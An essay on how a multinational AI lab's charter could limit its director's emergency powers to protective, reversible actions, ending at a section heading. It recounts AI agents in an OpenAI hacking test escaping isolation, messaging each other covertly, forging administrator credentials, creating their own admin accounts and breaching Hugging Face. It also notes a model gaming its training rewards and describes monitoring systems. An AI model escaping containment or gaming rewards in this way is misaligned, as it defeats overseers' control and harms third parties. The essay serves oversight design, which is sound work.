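# Limiting an AI lab director's emergency powers to protective and reversible actions

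## A joint AI lab, its director and the proposed limit

A joint AI lab is one that several states found, fund and govern together to build frontier AI models, which are at or near the limit of what the technology can do. A council of representatives from the member states makes the biggest decisions. It appoints a director, whom it can dismiss, to run the lab day to day. A security incident can be over before the council meets, so the founders have to settle in advance what the director may do alone. One proposed rule would let the director pause training, isolate a model, revoke access or lock down systems in an emergency without asking anyone first. It would also bar the director from releasing, deploying or handing over a model without the council's approval, however urgent the case seemed.

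No joint lab is operating as of December 2026. European governments have announced one, and researchers have published designs for others, so for now the rule is a question for people drafting charters.

### Weights, checkpoints and access

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called weights. Software sets the weights automatically in a training run, which takes thousands of specialised processors weeks or months. The software gives the model an example or a task, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process.

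Every so often the software saves a checkpoint to disk, containing the current weights and the data needed for the next adjustment to them. If someone stops the run or a machine fails, engineers can load the latest checkpoint and carry on. Stopping the run therefore wastes only the work done since the last checkpoint and the time that expensive processors stand idle.

The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external disk. A ten-gigabit-per-second line could transfer a copy out of the building in under 15 minutes. The original stays in place, so the lab may not notice the copying.

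Access credentials are the passwords, hardware keys and digital tokens that people and programs use to prove they are allowed into a computer system. Revoking a credential makes the system reject it from then on. AI models can also hold credentials if the lab has them work on its own computers.

That last case is an example of internal deployment. Deployment means using a model for real tasks, and it is internal when the work happens inside the lab, as when the model writes code for the researchers or watches the network for intruders. In external deployment, the users are outsiders, such as ministries, companies or the public. They usually send requests and get answers through an interface, while the weights stay on the lab's machines. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because no outsider sees it, but a model with credentials to the lab's own systems can do a lot of damage there.

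### Three designs for a joint lab

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. States would vote according to what they invest. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, in this case AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mainly European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI, named after the particle physics laboratory that twelve states founded in 1954. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most far-reaching proposal of the three. Its consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would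 ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power.

None of these is close to a finished charter. Forethought warns that its note is work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not address the politics of their moratorium.

### What exists in December 2026

The closest thing to a real joint lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the initiative will create a non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion in starting funds. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating states are "planning"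 to add 100 million hours a year on AI-training processors, also for five years, which is equivalent to roughly 11,400 processors running day and night. By comparison, Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost of a CERN for AI at €30–35 billion over its first three years.

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a joint lab for frontier models. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the organisers have yet to set up the lab or the consortium of states that will be its shareholder. They have not chosen the lab's leadership either, and operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. The licences under which the lab would publish its models are also undecided, which matters because the project advertises open science. The project has money and an advisory committee,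 and its founders still have time to write emergency powers into the statutes.

EFAI may not deserve comparison with CERN. Before the launch, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens of the research network CAIRNE complained in Science|Business that nothing the Commission had set up until then resembled a CERN for AI. They attributed CERN's success to six features, including a binding treaty and purely public funding. EFAI as planned has neither. Its states intend to form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which OECD's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025) describes as an instrument for speeding up and simplifying projects shared by several EU members. Companies are supplying much of the initial support.

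An earlier plan shows how dates can slip or projects can change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that a European Frontier AI Initiative of France, Germany and the Commission would launch in late March 2026. In its commentary *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the CERN blueprint, named security measures and agile governance among the things the organisers still had to get right. It is unclear how that plan relates to EFAI.

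Outside Europe, governments also worked on AI oversight and trade in 2026. In July, 29 states signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which is to promote cooperation and governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a September appeal by the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) adds that a mechanism for the United States and China to report serious AI incidents to each other was not yet operational. These initiatives concern models developed by others, and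 none sets up a lab with a director.

### What the council decides and what the director decides

Of the three designs, only the CERN blueprint describes both a council and a director in any detail. In it, Petropoulos and colleagues give each member state one seat on a Member Representative Board, weight the votes partly by investment and ask for a weighted supermajority on major decisions. The board appoints and can replace the Executive Director, sets the terms of membership, and approves significant decisions about scaling up a programme or spreading its results.

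A leadership team of five would handle all internal matters and report to the board every quarter. The Executive Director could overrule and dismiss the other four members. Petropoulos and colleagues borrow this division between board and leadership team from the European Space Agency, whose council oversees strategy while a Director General runs operations. Unlike CERN's governing body, which has a scientific and a political delegate from each country, their board would consist only of political representatives. They argue that states will try to steer such a lab anyway, and that it is better if they do so openly.

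Forethought's version has a board of governors with a seat for every country that supplies more than 1 percent of the investment. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can pass them alone with its 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions, which include deploying a model and releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, although the draft treaty at the end of the note requires only the votes. The scheme has no director, and the project would contract development out to one or more AI companies, so a drafter who wanted to apply the proposed limit would first have to create that position. Hausenloy and colleagues describe neither a council nor a director.

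Where the designs assign powers, they already prevent any single official from making the big decisions about release and external deployment. The proposed limit would keep that restriction in place during an emergency.

The limit is harder to apply to internal deployment. On a plain reading of the CERN blueprint, the Executive Director could deploy a model inside the lab in normal times, because internal decisions belong to the leadership. A rule that forbade this only in an emergency would give the director less power in an emergency than in normal times. Either the council has to approve internal deployments at all times, or the rule has to specify which ones it covers.

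### Why a director needs some power to act alone

If the council of a joint lab met once a quarter, as often as the leadership reports to it in the CERN blueprint, an incident on a random day would fall on average six or seven weeks before the next meeting. An extraordinary session would be quicker, but someone would still have to reach the representatives and explain a technical problem to them, and many would want instructions from their governments before voting. If stopping a model required the same consent as deploying one does in Forethought's scheme, at least six of the nine founding governments, spread from Berlin to Wellington, would have to agree.

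However, a terabyte of model weights can be copied out of the lab in about fifteen minutes. The time depends on the size of the model and the lab's connections. A well-built lab would limit outgoing traffic to slow the transfer, but this is a poor defence if it has to hold until governments have conferred.

Time can be short during training as well as during a theft. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a model can gain capabilities quickly while it is still in training, and they conclude that a lab needs constant oversight and a way to abort a run at signs of danger. Somebody on duty has to be able to abort the run, but they don't specify who.

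The director is the natural candidate to hold emergency powers because they are close to the systems, can be reached at night and answer to the council afterwards. One alternative is Forethought's proposal to give the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres, mainly to guard against a US takeover of the project. Another is a small emergency panel, always on call, that could approve urgent steps on the council's behalf. But a panel needs minutes or hours to hear the facts and agree, and the case for letting one person order a stop is strongest during that time.

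### The rule and its two conditions

The rule lists seven actions. In an emergency, the director may order the first four without anyone's prior approval. The last three always need the council's approval.

| Action | What it means in the lab | Director alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop a training run and keep its latest checkpoint | Yes |
| Isolate | Cut the machines that store the weights off from other networks | Yes |
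| Revoke | Cancel the credentials of a person, a program or an outside user | Yes |
| Lock down | Close systems or rooms to everyone except a response team | Yes |
| Release | Make a model or its weights available to people outside the lab | No |
| Deploy | Put a model to work on real tasks, inside or outside the lab | No |
| Transfer | Hand weights, technical secrets or control of a system to another party | No |

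The excluded actions overlap. A director who opened a model to hospitals in the member states would be both releasing and deploying it, and one who sent the weights to a defence ministry would be transferring them and arguably releasing them. Since the rule excludes all three actions, the label matters little. All three put a capability to new use or into new hands, often irreversibly. The rule doesn't stop the lab from ever doing these things. It also leaves open who may order the restart after a pause, and designers can give that power to the director, the council or the member states.

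The list of permitted actions is based on two conditions, and a director's order must meet both. An action is protective if it responds to an identified danger by reducing what a system can do or who can reach it, and gives nobody new capability. An action is reversible if the lab can later restore the earlier state and the burden of doing so is known and tolerable.

Being protective and being reversible are separate requirements, though they are easy to confuse because a pause usually meets both. Suppose a director learns that intruders are minutes away from the weights of a dangerous model and orders staff to erase every copy, including checkpoints. The order is protective because it keeps the model from the intruders and gives nobody a new capability. It is not reversible, since the lab could only get the model back by spending months training it again. Now suppose a director moves several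 thousand idle processors onto a training run to speed it up. This step is reversible because the director can take the processors back the next morning and return the run to the previous day's checkpoint. It is not protective, since it answers no danger and is meant to make a model more capable sooner.

The list and the conditions could also conflict. During a breach, the best defence might be an AI model that finds and repairs security holes faster than people can. Switching it on is a deployment, which the list forbids, even though the purpose is protective and the director could switch it off again. Or another developer might lose control of a system, and the joint lab might have a model or technical knowledge that would help contain it. Sharing either would be a transfer. A charter has to specify whether the named actions or the reasons behind them govern in such cases.

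### What there is to go on

Few people have written about this rule directly. It is a question of institutional design, and most of the evidence comes from its neighbours.

Designs for AI labs are the closest comparison in subject. They show where careful drafters would put the power to deploy or to stop, but nobody has yet run a joint lab under one. Actual stops at AI companies had real consequences and show what executives do under pressure, but a company's chief executive doesn't answer to a council of governments that may distrust one another. Other fields have given officials the power to halt something dangerous on the spot, in some cases for decades, and their experience shows how such powers work and how people abuse them. The comparison is weaker where the danger is theft, because an AI model, unlike a nuclear reactor, can be copied onto a disk.

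## Telling protective actions from release, deployment and transfer

A director giving an emergency order will nearly always call it protective, so the charter needs a test that other people can apply. The test could be based on the director's purpose, the order's effect, or its direction, meaning whether it restricts or expands what AI systems can do and who can access them. The choice matters because the same order can pass one test and fail another.

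An incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is useful for comparing the tests. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, meaning that a program carried out the actions they proposed on a real computer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous technology, recounts that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and reached the internet. Some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's staff eventually took all four actions that the proposed rule permits, though no such rule bound them.

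### Purpose, effect and direction

Under the purpose test, an order is protective if the director means to reduce harm. This excludes almost no orders. Sending model weights to a defence ministry so that it can prepare for attacks would pass, and so would speeding up training to get a defensive model before a rival gets an offensive one.

Companies already release models for protective reasons. Perez describes how Anthropic split a release in two in June 2026. The public got Claude Fable 5, with filters that diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers got the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. The release may well have been a good decision, but a director could have made it alone under the purpose test, which reliably stops only directors who admit to another motive.

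Under the effect test, an order is protective if it reduces harm, which nobody can know when the director gives it. On 8 July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, an internal store for software packages that the agents had overloaded. It also revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access. According to OpenAI's online timeline, on the same day the agents got back onto the internet by making Artifactory send requests for them, and they rebuilt their message board. Two days later, an agent pieced together 14 Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others. A council that judged by effect alone would have to say the revocation was not protective, although any competent engineer would have ordered it.

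Sometimes an action's effect never becomes clear. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it had learned of a way around the safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same software flaws. Users regained access on 1 July. It is hard to see how anyone could establish whether the weeks without the models prevented any attacks.

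The direction test compares the list of permissions at the lab before and after an order. Each entry names a person or program, a system, and something that person or program can do with it. The order passes if every entry in the later list, *A*, was already in the earlier list, *B* (*A* ⊆ *B*). Suppose an order deletes 400 entries and adds one, which lets the director copy the weights of a model they could previously only inspect. The order fails, even though the lab as a whole is much more closed than before. Engineers can work out much of such a list from the lab's access records before the order takes effect, without asking what anybody intended.

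But the direction test misses cases where taking something away does harm. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023), a plan for restricting AI models after deployment, warns that a full shutdown can break customers' applications and in some industries cost lives. Perez compares AI systems with chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the toxic release that the operators wanted to prevent. With AI, the hazard is that an agent stopped halfway leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent.

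Safeguards are another problem because they are systems with permissions too. A director who switches off a monitoring program or cancels an auditor's login shortens the list of permissions, but the models that the program was watching can then do more without being caught. The list therefore has to describe what each system can do given the safeguards around it, which is harder to determine from an access record.

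The test also does not account for relative power. If a lockdown shuts out everyone except the director, the director gains no new permission but becomes the only person who can use the model. And just as an order cutting off a thief would pass, so would an order cutting off one member state to pressure its government.

The direction test is still the only one of the three that a sceptic can apply in advance, so it makes sense to require every order to pass it. Requiring the director to name the danger in writing keeps the useful part of the purpose test and makes some pretexts harder to use. The effect test belongs in the council's review, where hindsight helps. Axios, for example, quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

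### Pausing

Engineers pause a training run by having the software finish its current step, write a checkpoint to disk and free the processors. They would usually do this because the model is gaining an unwanted capability or habit. A model can also do damage while it trains. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores on practice tasks, and many of these tasks involve running code and using tools, so the model is already acting on real computers.

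A model may still be in use after its training stops. Staff run it without changing its weights, which engineers call inference, whenever they test or use it. In its technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, OpenAI says it stopped the hacking tests on 20 July and then, on 25 July, all training and inference for the model at issue and for models derived from it. A charter that defined a pause as stopping a training run would cover only part of this, so a better charter would let the director stop the training, testing or use of any model.

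A pause can be narrow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The company also held back its largest planned run while smaller ones continued. Right after the incident, it had paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one to see which could safely resume. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause by training environment instead. The company paused only the higher-risk environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises its tasks, and most reinforcement learning had resumed within weeks.

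A director could pause one environment, one run, one model or everything. The narrower pauses would not disrupt outside users or most researchers. Even a wide pause should probably exempt safety research that the lab can do securely. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved its jobs to better-protected machines.

A checkpoint keeps whatever the model has learned, including unwanted behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments before it continued. A pause gives a lab time to decide which checkpoint to resume from and whether to change the environments, but that decision is part of the restart.

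### Isolating

Isolation protects against theft of the weights and against a model reaching systems outside the lab. Engineers block outgoing traffic at the firewall, remove private links to other networks and move the weights into storage that few people can open. They can also re-encrypt the files with new keys so that a thief who has the old keys cannot read them.

OpenAI did all of this in July. It first denied outbound network access to every job on the research service where the tests had run. It then put the affected model family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys. (Removing spare copies is a small step towards deleting a model, which raises separate questions about reversibility.) The company reported that the family's weights were locked down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down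 another, little-used checkpoint. A director can isolate only the copies the lab knows about, so a complete inventory of checkpoints is worth having before any emergency.

Cutting a model's direct outside connection may not be enough to isolate it. The agents in the hacking tests had no such connection, but they got out through Artifactory, a shared service that had one. An order to isolate a model therefore has to cover the services the model can reach.

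Isolation can range from cutting off a single model's files and machines to taking the whole lab offline. Staff can often keep working on the isolated machines, since much research needs no internet, but outside users lose access to the model. In a well-protected lab, isolation may differ little from normal operation. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so an emergency order there would mainly close the exceptions.

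### Revoking access

An administrator can revoke access when a particular person or program may be misusing a system. In the simplest case, the administrator deletes a password or key from the list the system accepts. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created for themselves.

Other systems issue digital passes that carry a cryptographic signature, and accept any pass whose signature is valid. The agents had read the signing key for Artifactory and used it to forge an administrator's pass. Cancelling individual passes doesn't stop an intruder who holds that key, because the intruder can forge another. The lab has to replace the key, which locks out everyone else until they get new passes. The director's power should therefore cover keys that many people depend on, as well as accounts under suspicion.

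A lab cannot revoke credentials it did not issue. The agents also held credentials for Hugging Face's systems, and only Hugging Face could cancel those. It had already replaced two of them when OpenAI called.

Revocation has a further advantage for AI models because, as Perez points out, a model acts only through the program that runs it. That program is conventional software, so closing its account or cutting its connection works whatever the model writes in reply. Perez distinguishes a hard stop, which takes away a system's identity and authorisations, from a soft stop, which reduces its permissions or tools.

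O'Brien and colleagues list finer controls for outside users. An operator can block one person or group, cap the number of requests, filter certain outputs, disable a feature or forbid a high-stakes use. It can also keep a list of customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when everyone else loses it. This is risky if attackers can take over the accounts on the list. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, the company cuts off everyone for this reason and moves its safety-critical customers to less capable systems or to human operators.

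How narrowly a lab can revoke access depends on what it knows about its users. The US order of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its other models running. A joint lab may have to cut off a single ministry or institute. If it has not recorded which accounts belong to whom, its director will have to suspend all users or leave access unchanged.

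### Locking down

A lockdown is for emergencies in which nobody yet knows which people, programs or machines to trust. The lab removes every account's access to the affected systems or rooms, then restores it for a short list of responders. The lab can also freeze changes, so that staff can read code and settings but not alter them.

OpenAI's response included a limited version of this. Responders disabled the 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used to pass messages, wiped and reinstalled machines they knew the agents had compromised, and started to rebuild the whole cluster. A director could close one repository, one cluster or an entire building. Cooling, fire alarms, monitoring and the logging that investigators will need later have to keep running during any of these closures.

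A lockdown is the permitted action most likely to fail the direction test by accident. Responders often need access they did not have the day before, such as to another team's logs, and a director may be tempted to give them administrator rights everywhere. The council can avoid this by approving a few response roles in advance, each with fixed permissions that stay inactive until a lockdown begins. The director then activates existing permissions instead of creating new ones. At least two people should hold such a role, so that a lockdown does not leave the director as the only person with access to the model.

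Someone also has to check that the order is genuine. Perez cites a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to the owner's. An attacker who can impersonate the director could use the emergency powers to close the lab.

People need to know in advance who has the right to pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes clarifying this. A lab that answers to several governments will have more to clarify than OpenAI, which has a clear chain of command.

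### What counts as a release

A charter could say that the lab releases a model when anyone outside its staff obtains the weights, or gains a use of the model that the council has not approved. Any change in use is then compared with what the council has approved. Suppose the director caps outside users at ten requests an hour during an attack. Lifting the cap later is a restart, because users get back what the council had already approved. Letting the same users run code through the same model for the first time, without the council's approval, is a release.

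Each stage of a staged rollout is also a release, as when a lab opens a model to ten hospitals, then to a hundred, then to the public. The council can approve the whole schedule at once, with conditions for each stage, and leave the director to carry it out. The director could not use an emergency to skip ahead. The council should also specify the safeguards in its approval, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different filters and very different users.

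Approval to offer a model through an interface, which the operator can close, should never include permission to release its weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, mainly because published weights cannot be recalled. Anyone who downloads them can remove the built-in safeguards with further training. Licences do little to prevent this because their terms are hard to enforce.

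### What counts as a deployment

Deployment is harder to define, since much of it happens inside the lab. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access and use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. That would include giving researchers access to the model to see how it behaves. The paper adds that companies often give staff versions that comply with any request, and that internal systems may read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do.

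A drafter cannot rely on existing law to define deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) found that several legal frameworks use "deploy" broadly enough to include a company's use of its own system. The European Union's AI Act refers to putting a system into service for "own use". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* interprets this as covering internal deployment, with a narrow exception for systems that serve only scientific research, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question. A European joint lab devoted to research might or might not qualify for the research exception.

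The charter could instead say that the lab deploys a model when it gives the model a real task, or gives a model already in use new tools, data or permissions. A task would count as real if somebody intends to use the result, or if the model has access to anything outside a sealed test environment. The second condition would cover evaluations like those in three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke into real computer systems because someone had mistakenly left the internet connection open.

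Under this definition, staff can keep using an approved model as before during an emergency, and they need the council's approval only to have the model do something new. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes much the same division for a US government project. A board with legal authority would approve the training of new models and any expansion of a system's permissions, while either technical staff or leadership could start an emergency pause. If a joint lab applied that rule at all times, the director's power over internal deployment would no longer shrink in a crisis.

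The drawback is that the council, or someone it appoints, must handle many small requests. A research lab might give its models new tools several times a week. The charter would need a threshold, perhaps based on whether the model can change systems outside its own workspace, and reasonable people will disagree about where to set it.

### What counts as a transfer

The charter could say that the lab transfers a system when another organisation or government obtains its weights in usable form, the technical secrets needed to rebuild it, or the power to direct it. An encrypted file is not in usable form if the key stays with the lab. The power to direct a system includes administrator rights and control of the data centre, so a director could not avoid the rule by leaving the weights in place and handing over the passwords. The lab can warn others that a system is dangerous without giving them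 any of these three things.

Sending the weights to a member state has to count as a transfer to another government, even though the member states own the lab together. Otherwise the director could send them to a ministry of one founding state and call it an internal matter. The state that hosts the machines needs special attention because its police can enter the building regardless of the charter.

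A joint lab's charter should define transfer by which organisation a person works for, not by nationality. The American order of June 2026 covered even Anthropic's own employees if they were foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models, and advises developers to consider internal controls on their users' nationality. Perez notes that the order's legal basis remains unpublished. In a lab whose staff come from seven or more countries, a definition based on nationality would count ordinary teamwork as a transfer. The charter cannot exempt the lab from national export law, so the founders would have to settle that conflict in their treaty.

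### Outside evaluators

Evaluators are outsiders who test a model for dangerous capabilities, usually before it goes to the public. Giving them access is a release under the definition above, unless the council has approved it. This strictness is warranted because evaluators often get more capability than any customer. The developer reduces the safeguards on the versions they test, since they learn little about whether an attack could succeed if the model refuses to attempt it. The open internet connection in the Anthropic incidents was in a third party's test environment.

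Anthropic has since asked its evaluators to run tests in a sealed environment that can reach only the model's own interface, and to check the seal before each evaluation. It also asked that the access keys stay outside that environment, that each prompt state what is in and out of scope, and that a monitor end the run if the model strays. A test that needs the internet requires a separate arrangement.

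A council could approve a list of evaluators and attach conditions of this sort. The director could then admit anyone on the list, even in an emergency, but could not add a name or waive a condition. If the evaluators send requests to the lab's machines, the weights stay where they are, so there is no transfer, but copying the weights to the evaluators' own computers would be a transfer.

### Five borderline actions

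These definitions settle most cases. The following five are harder, because each adds something in order to protect something else.

| Action | Director alone? | Reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return users to an older approved model | Yes | Users lose capability, and the council has already approved the older model for them | The older model has the same flaw, or the council has withdrawn its approval |
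| Install a new safety filter | Yes | The filter can only block requests, answers or actions | The director wants to reopen access because the filter is now in place |
| Move weights to a backup site during an attack | Only to a site that the council approved beforehand | A second copy is a second target, and new people may be able to reach it | Another organisation or government runs the site and holds the keys, which makes it a transfer |
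| Admit outside investigators | Yes for incident records, no for the model | Reading records gives nobody the use of a model | The records contain weights, training secrets or working attack code |
| Switch on a model that monitors other models | No, unless the council has approved that monitor | It is a real task with access to other systems, and so a deployment | The monitor can only raise an alarm or stop a task |

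Returning to an older model is the easiest of the five cases to classify. It counts as deployment on a literal reading, but it gives users less than the council had allowed them. O'Brien and colleagues treat such fallbacks as a normal part of incident response. They add that an operator may also have to withdraw earlier versions if it cannot tell whether going back to them would solve the problem.

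Installing a filter is usually harmless too. The one Anthropic built after its incidents blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But such filters are often AI models themselves, so a strict reader of the direction test would object that the lab has given a new program access to everything that passes through it. The test should exempt components that can only block, stop or raise an alarm, but the exemption should cover only their installation. Anthropic restored Fable 5 after training a filter against the known bypass. Judging a filter good enough to let users back in is a decision about a restart, so the exemption should not cover it.

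This exemption is difficult to apply to monitors. In OpenAI's system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The detectors would fall under the exemption. The investigators are harder to exempt because they are capable models that read sensitive material, and an unreliable monitor could conceal a real problem or report a false one. A monitor that could also repair systems or pursue an intruder would be a defensive system rather than just an alarm.

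Yet OpenAI believes that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but it suggests that refusing the director a monitor could lose valuable time. A drafter who gave this great weight might let the director switch on any monitor that cannot change other systems. A more cautious drafter would require prior approval, since the lab can test and approve its monitors long before it needs them. The computing power that monitoring requires will also limit the director in practice. OpenAI estimates this at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models being monitored.

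Disputes about investigators are likely to be over who chooses them. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI later acknowledged warning signs from before that period. A director whose own conduct is in question should be able to let investigators in quickly, because records disappear, but the council ought to set the investigators' mandate. The director would also have to remove working attack code from the material given to investigators, or get approval to share it.

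Whether copying the weights to a backup site is protective depends on the attack. A copy elsewhere preserves the weights if intruders want to destroy them, but if they want to steal them, the move creates another copy and sends it over a network that they may be watching. The director may not know what the intruders want. Drafters from the host state and from the other members could easily disagree about backup sites too, because a backup in a second country gives a second government physical access to the machines. The lab could make most of these moves unnecessary by depositing an encrypted copy at an agreed site before any emergency, with the keys held elsewhere. This would not help with a model still in training, whose latest checkpoint may be only a few hours old.

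## What makes an action reversible

Almost any order is reversible in some sense, so a director could defend nearly anything under a loosely worded charter. The definition therefore requires that the lab can restore the earlier state with known and tolerable losses. That state includes three things: the technical state (weights, checkpoints, machines and permissions), what the people affected had before the order (such as a working service, a research schedule or a lead over competitors), and the secrecy of information outsiders do not yet know. A lab can restore one of these without restoring the others.

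### Files, time and secrets

The technical state is usually the easiest to restore. Engineers resuming a run from its checkpoint may find that another team is using the processors or that some credentials have expired, but they can usually fix these problems in hours or days.

Lost time is harder to reverse. A training run paused for three weeks finishes about three weeks late unless the lab finds extra processors. Competitors keep training in the meantime, and the lab can't recover any lead it lost just by resuming the run. If a hospital's model is offline on Tuesday, the lab can restore it on Wednesday and refund the subscription, but somebody has already had to do Tuesday's work by hand.

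Disclosure cannot be undone. A lab can make a leaked password worthless by replacing it, but leaked model weights keep working for whoever has them. Emergency orders can also disclose information, usually on a smaller scale. An intruder who suddenly loses access learns that the intrusion has been noticed, and when a lab takes a public model offline, everyone learns that something is wrong.

### Ranking six actions

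The table ranks the four permitted actions, together with deleting and publishing weights, from 1 (easiest to undo) to 6 (hardest).

| Action | Technical state | Position of those affected | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2: training resumes from the checkpoint | 2: the run finishes late | 3: staff and partners may talk |
| Isolate | 4: engineers reconnect machines and move files back | 3: outside users lose the model for a while | 2: outsiders see an outage but learn little about its cause |
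| Revoke | 3: the lab issues new credentials | 1: usually only a few users lose access | 5: an intruder learns that somebody has noticed |
| Lock down | 5: staff check or rebuild machines before reopening | 4: nearly all work stops | 4: responders may see files they would not normally see |
| Delete weights | 6: the lab has to train a new model | 5: users and researchers lose the model for months | 1: nothing leaks |
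| Publish weights | 1: the lab's own copy is unchanged | 6: everyone who downloads the model catches up for good | 6: nobody can recall the copies |

The middle ranks are approximate because they depend on how much an order covers and how long it lasts. A month-long pause of all training burdens people more than an hour's lockdown. The bottom ranks are more certain. Deletion does the most technical damage, and publication is the hardest to undo in the other two senses.

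Publication ranks first in the technical column, so a purely technical test would be useless. A director could publish the weights and truthfully report that every file in the lab was unchanged. Adding up the ranks doesn't work either, because locking down the lab and publishing the weights both total 13, even though staff can end a lockdown by reopening the building and publication is permanent.

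A better charter would set a separate requirement for each sense. It could demand that the technical state be fully restorable, and that the order disclose nothing that would help an outsider run or rebuild the model. It can't demand that people's position be fully restored, since even an hour's pause takes an hour they can't get back. It needs to limit that loss instead, most simply by putting a time limit on the order. The words "known and tolerable" in the definition matter most for this requirement.

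### Deleting weights

Deleting a model's weights is the clearest case of a protective action that a lab cannot undo. Even months of retraining won't produce exactly the same weights, because training involves some randomness. Deletion also prevents investigators from examining the model that caused the trouble.

The best argument for letting a director delete weights is that theft is also irreversible. If thieves are about to get the only copies of a dangerous model, a rule against irreversible actions protects the lab's investment but leaves the rest of the world at risk.

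Whether deletion is right depends on how likely milder measures, such as isolation, are to fail. Suppose retraining would cost the lab 300 and a theft would do harm worth 5,000, in the same units. If deletion is certain to prevent the theft, it is justified when the chance that isolation fails is above 6 percent (300 ÷ 5,000). A director is unlikely to know during a breach whether that chance is 3 percent or 12 percent.

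Deletion isn't certain to work either. It doesn't affect copies that have already left the lab, and staff can overlook a copy in the building, as OpenAI did in July with a little-used checkpoint. In most attacks over a network, disconnecting the storage is at least as quick as erasing it and protects nearly as well. Deletion has a clearer advantage when someone tries to take the machines themselves. If the host government sent police to seize them, the other member states might want the director to erase everything, but the host state would surely object to a charter that allowed it.

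An encrypted backup at an agreed site would avoid much of this problem, because the director could erase every copy in the building without losing the model. The charter should then treat destroying the last key as deletion, since nobody could open the backup without it.

### "As far as possible" in international law

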